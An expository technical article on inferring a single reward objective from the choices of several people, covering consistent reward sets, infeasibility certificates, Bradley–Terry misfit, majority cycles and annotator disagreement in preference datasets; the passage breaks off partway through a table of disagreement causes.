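# Learning an objective from several people when no single objective fits all their behavior

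## How observed choices become constraints on an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes how someone behaves and infers what that person is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a scoring rule and the program searches for behavior that scores well. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reason for inferring the scoring rule instead, which is that writing one by hand takes a lot of trial and error when several aims conflict. Their example is a car merging onto a crowded freeway, which has to match the traffic's speed while keeping clear of the cars in front and behind. Recordings of people doing the task are often easier to get.

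Developers of language models use a closely related idea. They show people pairs of AI responses, ask which is better, and fit a scoring rule to the answers. In both cases, much of the theory assumes that all the data come from one person, or from people who want the same thing. When people want different things, a learner that treats every choice as a binding condition can be left with no scoring rule that fits all the choices, even though each person's choices make sense on their own.

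The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a road. The demonstrator, the person whose behavior the learner observes, takes an action such as braking, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. An objective, or reward function, assigns a number to each state or each state-action pair. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The learner is given the states and actions and must infer the objective, assuming that the demonstrator follows a policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

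### One choice, one inequality

Suppose someone asks an AI system a question, gets three answers and picks one. Each answer has two features, thoroughness and readability. Answer A is thorough but unreadable, with features (1, 0). Answer B is readable but not thorough, (0, 1). Answer C is fairly good on both, (0.6, 0.6).

We can model a person's objective as a weighted sum w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features of option x and w is the vector of weights. Abbeel and Ng modeled an expert this way in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the features can be as complicated as one likes. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that a neural network can supply them. However, the learner does need features that cover what the person cares about.

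If the person picks x when y was available, and picks the best option by their own lights, then w·φ(x) ≥ w·φ(y). Rearranged, this is

w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ 0.

The difference φ(x) − φ(y) is a vector in the space of possible weights. Every w within 90 degrees of this vector satisfies the inequality and every other w violates it, so one choice between two options rules out half of the space. A choice among more options gives several inequalities. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023), demonstrating one of k possible actions yields k − 1 inequalities, one for each action the demonstrator passed over.

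In the example, let the weight on thoroughness be t, between 0 and 1, and the weight on readability be 1 − t. Then A scores t, B scores 1 − t, and C scores 0.6 whatever t is. If a person picks A, it must score at least as high as B, so t ≥ 0.5, and at least as high as C, so t ≥ 0.6. The second constraint implies the first, so the comparison with B adds no information.

The objectives that fit all of a person's choices form that person's consistent set, called the feasible reward set in the technical literature. The set is convex. If w and w′ both satisfy an inequality of this form, so does any weighted average of them, because a weighted average of two nonnegative numbers is also nonnegative. With a single unknown like t, a convex set is an interval. Convexity lets standard software search the set quickly even when there are thousands of unknowns. Each new choice either shrinks the set or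 leaves it unchanged.

### Choices that unfold over time

A driver who brakes is choosing everything that braking leads to, so the features of the present moment are not enough. The remedy is to replace φ with expected feature totals. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted sum of features that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the objectives that make a given policy optimal. In the form that Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give to the result, these are the weights with

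w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that is best there, and every alternative b. It is the same inequality as before with longer-sighted features.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to get around a patch of mud. An observer can conclude that crossing the mud is at least as bad for the robot as taking two extra steps, but can't tell from this trip how much worse it is. If the robot later drives through mud when the alternative is a four-step detour, the observer can conclude that crossing is no worse than four extra steps. Each trip rules out different objectives, and some trips rule out very few. In a six-cell grid world that Brown and Niekum work through, one perfectly good demonstration is consistent with both kinds of cell being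 equally unpleasant. A demonstration of the same policy from another corner would have ruled this out.

There is a second way to write the sequential version, and it is the one that scales best to several people. For each state and action, let d(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which the demonstrator is in state s and takes action a, scaled so that all the frequencies add up to one. The value of a policy is then r·d, the reward of each state–action pair times how often it comes up. So the demonstrator has in effect picked one list of frequencies, d_E, from the set of all lists that some policy could produce. Regret is how much worse d_E scores than the best list in that set:

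regret(r, d_E) = max over achievable d of r·d − r·d_E.

An objective r belongs to the consistent set exactly when this regret is zero.

Checking this directly would mean comparing the demonstrator with every possible policy. Even a toy problem with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 deterministic ones. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, avoid the enumeration with linear programming, the standard technique for optimizing under linear conditions. Give each state a number v(s), to be read as a ceiling on what anyone can earn from there. The ceilings are valid if, for every state and action,

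v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected v at the next state).

The demonstrator is optimal if, for some valid set of ceilings, (1 − γ) times the average ceiling over starting states equals r·d_E. Nobody can earn more than a valid ceiling, so nobody can do better than a person who reaches it. Every condition is linear in r and v together. The toy problem has 20 inequalities and one equation, and the consistent set is a polytope, a region with flat sides.

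The set of rewards that fit a demonstrator's choices tends to be large. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, restate a recipe for building every reward in the set. The recipe assigns any number V(s) to each state, sets the reward to V(s) minus γ times the expected V at the next state, and then subtracts any penalty of zero or more from the reward for actions the demonstrator never takes. The only other constraints are bounds on the size of the rewards.

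The learner also has to estimate d_E from N recorded runs. Kim, Zhang and their co-authors proved that, where the data cover the relevant behavior, the demonstrator is close to optimal under every objective in the estimated set, with a statistical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Their proof assumes a single expert whose behavior is optimal.

### Comparing two AI responses

An annotator, a person who judges AI outputs, usually compares two responses and says which is better. Brown and colleagues show that a preference between two courses of action gives a constraint of the type already derived, and Kim, Zhang and their co-authors add such comparisons to their linear program as extra rows. When each course of action is a single response to a prompt, the constraint is again w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ 0, with features that describe the prompt and response together.

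A single comparison carries less information than a choice from a full menu. An annotator who sees only answers A and B and prefers A reveals that t ≥ 0.5. Picking A from all three answers would reveal that t ≥ 0.6.

Large sets of comparisons also contain a lot of repetition. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues collected 100 comparisons from an artificial human with a known objective and used them to build a test of whether another agent shared that objective. One version of the test needed only six of the 100 to be perfectly accurate. In a first pilot, a test built from real people's comparisons was 72% accurate. One pilot is weak evidence, but a drop like this would be expected if real people choose less consistently than a formula does.

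### Keeping the whole set or picking one objective

Most practical systems never compute a consistent set. They assume a probabilistic model of how people choose and look for the single objective that makes the data most likely. For pairwise comparisons the usual model is the Bradley–Terry model, which, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. It gives every option a score r and sets

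P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

If x and the alternative have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. If x scores one point higher, it is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. In language-model training, r is typically a neural network that scores a response to a prompt, and developers then use it to steer the model.

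The two approaches diverge as soon as an annotator is inconsistent. Suppose an annotator sees the same pair ten times and prefers x seven times. Seven constraints require r(x) ≥ r(y) and three require r(x) ≤ r(y), so the only objectives left are those that score x and y equally. The Bradley–Terry fit instead gives x a lead of ln(7/3), about 0.85, and treats the three dissenting answers as noise, which is surely more sensible if those three answers were slips. But the Bradley–Terry fit has trouble with a perfectly consistent annotator. Once some w ranks every pair correctly, doubling w makes the observed choices more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and the learner needs some outside limit on w.

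Now suppose that the ten answers came from ten people. The arithmetic of the fit is the same, but the "noise" is now three people who disagree with the other seven. A Bradley–Terry fit always returns scores, even if they match no one's preferences. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when the model is wrong, the fit returns the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical distance, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs someone chose to ask about.

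*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists circular preferences and differences among annotators as violations of the Bradley–Terry model's assumption. Fang and colleagues explain the model's limitation by comparing the number of pairwise probabilities with the number of free scores. With ten options, the model has nine free scores to reproduce 45 probabilities.

Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need not get the probabilities right as long as it gets the order right. This brings likelihood fitting much closer to the constraint view, which uses only the order. But their argument holds only if there is one correct order.

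Simulations by Kim, Zhang and their co-authors in 2024 provide some experimental support for the constraint approach. Using 10 states and 2 actions, they compared their linear program with a cautious likelihood method built on the Bradley–Terry model. The linear program's error fell faster than the likelihood method's as comparisons accumulated. However, the simulated evaluator always preferred the option that was truly better, as the constraints assume, so the result is little evidence of how the approach would perform with annotators who make mistakes.

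Poiani and colleagues describe keeping the whole set as postponing the choice of a reward, but somebody eventually has to act on the set. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat every reward in the set as equally plausible, warn that an arbitrary pick may fail in use, and propose choosing whatever performs best under the least favorable reward. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), they use the set's center to represent it. Both methods need the set to contain something useful.

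### Objectives that fit anything

If the reward is zero everywhere, or any other constant, every policy is optimal, so the objective is consistent with any behavior. Such trivial objectives satisfy every "at least as good as" constraint because both sides are equal, but they don't explain any of the observed choices. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as a key issue in 2000.

Normalization is the simplest way to exclude trivial objectives. Lee and colleagues require the weight vector to have length one. This excludes the all-zero objective and fixes the scale, which is arbitrary because doubling every weight changes no choice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one, but note that this still allows the objective that spreads the total evenly over all states and actions. Normalization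 can also leave objectives on the edge of the set, under which the demonstrated behavior ties with something the demonstrator would never do.

A margin deals with both. Instead of asking that x score at least as high as y, the learner asks that it win by some amount δ > 0:

w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ δ.

Requiring the chosen option to score higher than each alternative by a margin δ > 0 rules out constant objectives. The margin is meaningful only if w is normalized, since otherwise one could meet any δ by scaling up w. It also assumes that the person strictly prefers the chosen option, so someone who is indifferent between two options and picks one at random will violate it.

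Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the objective that most separates the demonstrated policy from its rivals. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate this as an optimization problem that standard solvers can handle. It maximizes the gap between the chosen action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards, weighted by λ. Each reward must stay within a fixed bound, because otherwise the gap could grow without limit. If λ is too high, the best solution is again all zeros. On a 16 × 16 grid with a known objective, the recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones and implied the same action in 94% of states. Choosing the objective by margin can therefore work well when there is only one demonstrator, who is fully consistent.

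Conflicting choices can make the learned objective trivial. Zhu and colleagues warn that the solver is likely to return all zeros when an expert alternates between contradictory subgoals, and Kim, Zhang and their co-authors report the same danger with conflicting comparisons. If the data contain both "x over y" and "y over x", the two constraints together force w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) = 0, which makes the objective flat along that direction. Contradictions in enough directions make it flat everywhere. The software reports no error because the all-zero objective is a valid solution. "No objective fits" therefore means that no nontrivial objective fits, and any test for an empty set has to exclude trivial objectives first.

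### Nine people and three answers

Nine people now choose among the three answers from earlier. Each person's t can be anything from 0 to 1, and each picks the answer that scores best under their own t.

| Choice | People | Scores the choice must beat or equal | Consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 4 | t ≥ 1 − t and t ≥ 0.6 | 0.6 ≤ t ≤ 1 |
| B = (0, 1) | 3 | 1 − t ≥ t and 1 − t ≥ 0.6 | 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.4 |
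| C = (0.6, 0.6) | 2 | 0.6 ≥ t and 0.6 ≥ 1 − t | 0.4 ≤ t ≤ 0.6 |

Each person's choices are consistent with one another and allow a wide range of values for t. But no single t fits all nine, because t must be at least 0.6 to fit the people who chose A and at most 0.4 to fit the people who chose B.

The values of t that fit the people who chose C lie between the ranges for A and B and share an endpoint with each. At t = 0.6, answers A and C tie, so that value technically satisfies all six people who chose either one. The same is true at t = 0.4 for the five who chose B or C. Requiring the chosen answer to win by any positive margin rules out these ties. C's largest lead is 0.1, at t = 0.5, where it scores 0.6 and the others each score 0.5, so a larger required margin would leave no objective that fits the two people who chose C, even on their own.

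Restricting t to the range from 0 to 1 also matters, because it assumes that everybody counts thoroughness and readability as good things. If the weights could be negative, (−1, −1) would satisfy the four people who chose A and the three who chose B, because A and B tie at −1 and C comes last at −1.2. These weights are an absurd account of what those seven people want, but a learner that normalized only the length of the weight vector would accept them. The two people who chose C rule them out. With all nine people and no normalization, the only weights left are (0, 0), which give all three answers the same score.

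## How to tell that no objective fits, and which people conflict

The conflict among the nine people is easy to see from their intervals when there is a single unknown, but with hundreds of weights the learner has to compute whether the nine consistent sets share a point. One linear program can do this because every constraint is linear.

### One number that tests for a fit

Treat the margin δ as an unknown and look for the weights that make it as large as possible:

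maximize δ, subject to w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ δ for every choice of x over y by every person,

with the weights nonnegative and summing to one. The result is the widest margin by which a single objective can make everybody's choices win. If it is positive, some objective makes every choice strictly best. If it is zero, objectives fit only by way of ties. If it is negative, nothing fits even with ties, and its size is the amount by which at least one choice has to lose.

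| People included | Best margin | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 who chose A | 0.4 | t = 1 | Fits |
| The 3 who chose B | 0.4 | t = 0 | Fits |
| The 2 who chose C | 0.1 | t = 0.5 | Fits |
| A and C together | 0 | t = 0.6 | Fits only if A and C tie |
| B and C together | 0 | t = 0.4 | Fits only if B and C tie |
| A and B together | −0.1 | t = 0.5 | No fit |
| All nine | −0.1 | t = 0.5 | No fit |

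It makes sense to run the program on each person separately first. A negative margin for one person means that person's own choices are incompatible, which is a different problem from disagreement between people.

A test that drops both δ and the normalization always finds a fit, because w = 0 satisfies every constraint. For all nine people, the software would return "feasible" even though their choices conflict. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, survey the branch of operations research that infers objectives from decisions, and assume at one point that the permitted parameters exclude zero, to prevent trivial solutions. Excluding zero would still allow the weights (−1, −1) for the people who chose A or B. Requiring nonnegative weights that sum to one rules out both zero and (−1, −1).

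The same approach works for behavior that unfolds over time. Chan and colleagues report that when all the decisions solve the same underlying problem, they can share one set of auxiliary variables. For drivers on the same road, these variables are the ceilings v(s), which depend on the reward and the road but not on who is driving. In the toy problem with 10 states and 2 actions, nine demonstrators need the same 20 inequalities as one, plus nine equations instead of one. Constant rewards still satisfy all of these constraints. A linear fix is to require each person's behavior to score at least δ higher than random behavior, keep the rewards within fixed bounds, and maximize δ. With a constant reward, δ cannot exceed zero.

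### The contradiction behind an empty set

When nothing fits, there is a short proof of it. Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, guarantees that if a set of them has no solution, some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, reduces to a plain falsehood. Take one person who chose A and one who chose B. Their comparisons with C give

t − 0.6 ≥ 0 and 0.4 − t ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the unknown t and leaves −0.2 ≥ 0, which is false, so no value of t can satisfy both people. A sum like this is a certificate of infeasibility, and anyone can check it by addition without trusting the solver. With weights of one half each, the sum is −0.1, the best margin in the table. Linear-programming solvers compute such weights as a by-product, so the certificate requires no extra computation.

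The people whose constraints have positive weight in the sum form a conflicting group. There can be many such groups. In the example, each of the four people who chose A conflicts with each of the three who chose B, so the solver may return any of 12 pairs. The certificate also doesn't determine whom to set aside. Setting aside both people in the returned pair leaves three who chose A and two who chose B, who still conflict.

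Reading a certificate can help show whether people want different things or the features are too crude. If one person strictly prefers x to y and another strictly prefers y to x, their constraints cancel whatever the features are. Other contradictions exist only because the features are too crude. Suppose one person picks a thorough answer over a balanced one for a question about drug interactions, and another picks a readable answer over a balanced one for a question about a film. If thoroughness and readability are the only features, these two people conflict just as the A and B choosers do. But one objective fits both if the learner can weight thoroughness differently for medical questions.

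### How many people a conflict needs

Helly's theorem limits the size of the smallest conflicting group. If a finite collection of convex sets in m dimensions has no point in common, then some m + 1 or fewer of those sets have no point in common. Each person's consistent set is convex. With d features and weights that sum to one, only d − 1 weights can vary freely, so m = d − 1. Therefore, if no objective fits everyone, some group of at most d people conflicts. The example has two features, so some pair must conflict, and one person who chose A and one who chose B are such a pair.

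With three features, checking pairs of people is no longer enough. Suppose the features are thoroughness, readability and accuracy, and their weights add up to 1. Three people each prefer an answer that scores 1 on one feature and 0 on the other two to an answer that scores 0.4 on all three. The feature that scores 1 is different for each person, and each person's choice requires a weight of at least 0.4 on it. Any two of the choices fit a single objective that puts a weight of 0.5 on each of those two people's features and 0 on the third. No objective fits all three choices, because the weights would have to add up to at least 1.2.

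The bound relies on a linear normalization. If the learner only fixes the length of the weight vector, as some do, d + 1 people may be needed.

For the toy problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the reward has 20 entries, so any conflict can be shown with at most 20 people. For a neural network with thousands of features, the bound will usually exceed the number of annotators, so it doesn't help. With a hundred people and five features, searching through all the groups would mean checking about 75 million groups of five. The linear program instead finds a conflicting group in one run. If the solver stops at a corner of the feasible region, as the standard simplex method does, it gives positive weight to at most d constraints.

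### Pooled comparisons and cycles

These tests need a record of who chose what, and they treat every choice as free of error, so a single mistake can produce a conflict. A pooled fit uses only how often each response beats each other response, but you can still test whether one objective could have produced those frequencies.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of x beating y, that is ln(p/(1 − p)), equal r(x) − r(y). Go around any loop of three responses and the scores cancel:

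(r(x) − r(y)) + (r(y) − r(z)) + (r(z) − r(x)) = 0.

If the observed log-odds around a loop don't sum to zero, no scores reproduce the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) has an example with three responses in a loop, where each beats the next two times in three. Every log-odds term is ln 2, so the sum is 3 ln 2, about 2.08. The best Bradley–Terry fit is the trivial objective, which gives all three responses the same score, because each wins exactly half of its comparisons overall.

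This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the textbook example, in which a third of the people rank the responses x, y, z, a third rank them y, z, x, and a third rank them z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, which is called a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle.

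A majority cycle among people who answer carefully proves that they don't share an objective, but people can conflict without one, as the nine people do. If one of the two people who chose C prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A, then C beats A by 5 votes to 4, A beats B by 5 to 4, and C beats B by 6 to 3. The majorities rank the options C, A, B, with no cycle. The log-odds around the loop sum to about −0.25 rather than zero, but one person changing sides on A versus B would move the sum by 0.45. With nine voters, nobody could distinguish this from noise, so the conflict that was obvious from the individual choices is barely visible in the pooled votes.

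Larger samples allow a proper statistical test. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) split the pairs' average outcomes into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. Their test fits scores to the data and adds up the squared differences between the observed averages and those the scores predict, weighting each pair by how often it was compared. They developed the test mainly for comparisons with a numerical result, such as a points difference, and found persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams.

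They also proved that if the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that they contain no cycle of comparisons leading back to where it started, the scores fit perfectly and the test can detect nothing. AI datasets with only two responses per prompt are an extreme case. Each prompt has a single comparison, so its responses can't form a cycle, however much the annotators disagree. Conflicts could still appear through features that different prompts share.

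Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, test whether win–loss data could have come from any Bradley–Terry model. When all pairs of n items are compared k times each, the smallest departure a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so more items help as much as more comparisons per pair. They also show that a departure on the order of 1/√n is enough for the model's ranking to differ from a ranking by average win rate, so fairly small misfits can affect which response ranks higher.

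However, the model can fail to fit for reasons other than disagreement between people. Makur and Singh give the example of home advantage in sport, which the standard model can't represent. Annotators who favor whichever response they read first would cause a similar misfit.

### Richer features can expose more of the disagreement

A reward model can separate two responses only if its features do. Dong and colleagues ask what happens to a pooled fit as the features become finer. They measure excess loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the comparisons than someone who knew the true win rates, and they show that it splits exactly into two parts:

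excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

Embedding loss is the information lost when different responses have the same features. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true win rates and their averages over all pairs with the same features. Agreement cost is the divergence between those averages and the model's predictions. It arises because the model has to explain the averages with a single score per response.

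Their three-response cycle illustrates the split. If x has the features (1, 0), y has (0, 1) and z has (1, 1), a model that receives only the first feature cannot distinguish x from z. Since x beats y two times in three and z beats y one time in three, their average win rate against y is one half. All the averages are one half, so equal scores reproduce them perfectly and the agreement cost is zero. The whole excess loss, about 0.057 per comparison of two different responses, is embedding loss. If the model receives both features, it can distinguish all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero. But the best scores are still equal, and the same 0.057 is now agreement cost.

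Dong and colleagues ran experiments on simulated data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of AI responses in multi-turn conversations). They used a pretrained language encoder to produce the features for the real data. On all three real datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they used more feature dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though they say only that this may be true for MT-Bench.

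The agreement cost rose in these datasets as the features became finer, but it doesn't have to. Dong and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on the cost can't fall. The cost itself can fall if, for example, the true win rates fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. It can then be positive with coarse features, because averages of such rates need not fit the model, but it is zero once the features separate all the responses. The intermediate optimum is hard to attribute to the richness of the features. Dong and colleagues assume that finer features keep every distinction that coarser ones make, so any scores available with coarse features are also available with fine ones, and the lowest achievable loss on the pooled data cannot go up. If the measured total does go up, the cause must lie in how they obtained or restricted the scores. For reward models they used gradient descent, which may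 have stopped short of the optimum. For direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, they evaluated a fixed model without refitting it at each dimension.

A low agreement cost may mean only that the features don't capture what people disagree about. A high agreement cost doesn't prove that there are majority cycles, since the nine people have none and their log-odds still don't sum to zero.

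### How likely majority cycles are

Liu and colleagues require only that the response a majority prefers in each pair get the higher score, which is a weaker standard than an exact fit. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

For three responses, they sampled the ways in which a population can divide among the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. For n responses and at least three annotators, each of whom draws a ranking at random with all rankings equally likely, they prove that

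P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches one exponentially fast as the number of *responses* grows. Dong and colleagues, summarizing this result, write that it does so as the annotator pool grows, which is a misreading. With three responses and three people who rank them at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Adding more people raises it toward a limit of about 9%, nowhere near one.

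How much the theorem implies about real annotators depends on how the random rankings are distributed. If all rankings are equally likely, people have no tendency to prefer good responses to bad ones, which Liu and colleagues concede can be unrealistic. They therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight λ and people tend to rank responses with larger weights higher. The bound keeps its form, but its constants now depend on the number of annotators and the range of the weights.

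This is more realistic, but its assumptions rule out the kind of disagreement at issue here. In the Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks x above y is λ(x)/(λ(x) + λ(y)). That is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = ln λ, so a single objective describes the population exactly. The cycles come from asking a small panel about many responses of similar strength, where majorities are close to coin tosses. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights are unequal, cycles become rarer as the panel grows and eventually vanish. The theorem also keeps all the weights within fixed bounds however many responses there are, which excludes hopelessly bad responses.

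Real disagreement has more structure than this, which can make cycles more or less likely. Cycles may be impossible when people differ along one dimension, as the nine people do, but if people fall into three camps with rotated rankings, a cycle is certain and more data won't remove it. Liu and colleagues cite a real case of cyclic preferences that Kurrild-Klitgaard documented in 2001, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often cycles occur. Datasets with several judges per item make it possible to measure how often annotators disagree at all.

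A cycle also needn't affect which response is best. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. No objective reproduces all the majorities, yet the fourth response is the obvious winner. Some voting rules pick a response that beats all the others whenever one exists, and others can still choose when none does.

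### A conflict depends on the assumed model of behavior

The tests so far assume that people choose what they consider best, perhaps with some noise. Without an assumption of this kind, no test could find a conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns, a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behavior, including the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any reward and any behavior, some planner turns that reward into that behavior, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior.

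For the nine people, this means t = 0.9 fits everyone. The four who chose A are rational, the three who chose B always pick the answer they consider worst, which is B at t = 0.9, and the two who chose C always pick the one they consider second best. This explanation is implausible, but it is consistent with all nine choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such stories. A rational planner with the reward "do exactly what this person does" is about as simple as an explanation of the behavior can be, and so is a perfectly irrational planner with the opposite reward. A realistic account of human biases is more complex than either.

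In a post on the Alignment Forum, Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which the agent presses a different button. The switch may have overridden what the agent wanted, freed it to do what it wanted all along, or changed what it wants. Knowing the agent's complete program isn't enough to tell which of these happened. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. They also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

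An empty set is therefore evidence that either people have different objectives or some of them don't behave as the model assumes. In the second case, people with the same objective can appear to conflict. Suppose two people both value a quick result at 1 and a better result at 2, and the better one takes three steps longer. The first person has a discount factor of 0.9 per step, so the better result is worth 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46 now, and they wait for it. The second has a discount factor of 0.7, so the better result is worth only about 0.69, and they take the quick one. A learner that assumes 0.9 for both gets opposite constraints on the same comparison, and if the constraints require any positive margin, no objective satisfies both.

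How much a wrong model matters depends on which part is wrong. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) summarize results for the usual models of behavior. They ask whether a learner that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong link between reward and behavior still learns a reward that implies the right optimal behavior. The assumption of perfect optimality, on which the hard constraints rest, is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, is robust to moderate errors. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world. The follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), extends this last result to arbitrarily small errors.

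These worst-case results about a single demonstrator show that the learned reward can be badly wrong, but they don't measure how often false conflicts arise between people. Discounting and dynamics also hardly matter when an annotator compares two finished responses.

Differences in how carefully people choose are a more likely problem there. The 2024 follow-up found that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in its temperature, the parameter for how noisy a person's choices are, but that result applies to one person at a time and fails when people are pooled. Suppose two annotators both score three responses 0, 1 and 2, and the second is four times as sensitive to differences in score. In their pooled choices, a response beats the one just below it about 86% of the time, and the top response beats the bottom one about 94% of the time. The log-odds for the two single steps add up to 3.57,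 but the log-odds for the direct comparison of top and bottom are 2.76. The loop fails to close by 0.82, more than three times the discrepancy for the nine people, even though the two annotators agree on every score.

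## What datasets with several judges per item show

If two annotators have opposite strict preferences on even one pair of responses, no single objective can fit all the judgments in a dataset, and real datasets contain thousands of these disagreements. How a developer should handle a disagreement depends on its cause. The two annotators may want different things, they may have read the request differently, or one of them may have missed a mistake or clicked without caring.

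### How often annotators disagree

Measuring disagreement requires several judgments of the same item. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, point out that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge all the labels into one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual labels from two datasets with several annotators per item. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of AI responses. Four annotators judged each pair, either calling a tie or choosing a response and marking the preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. A one-point gap between an annotator's two scores counts as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a significant one.

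Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements in which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The original public version of HelpSteer2 excluded the pairs with high disagreement, so measurements on that version would underestimate disagreement.

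Raw rates like these are hard to interpret because two people who click at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose two annotators each prefer the first response half the time, and they disagree on 30 pairs out of 100. If their labels were unrelated, they would disagree on about 50, so kappa (κ) is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for unrelated labels. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors weighted each disagreement by the squared distance between the labels, so opposite significant preferences, which are four steps apart on a five-point scale, count 16 times as much as a one-step difference. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means the squared disagreement was 73% and 61% of what unrelated labels would have produced.

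That much disagreement doesn't prove that the annotators have different objectives. Suppose four people share one objective that scores one response two points above the other, and they choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Each picks the better response about 88% of the time, so all four agree on about 60% of such pairs and split on the other 40%. MultiPref defines a split differently, so the match with its 39% is a coincidence, but ordinary noise could produce splits at this rate.

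### What the disagreements are about

Zhang, Wang and their co-authors read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. One pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%, and the refusal categories overlap.

| Cause | Example or explanation | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
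| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two comic poems about refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two levels of physics in explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Two readings of "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to advise on physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over capability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
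| Complying or refusing | One response helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
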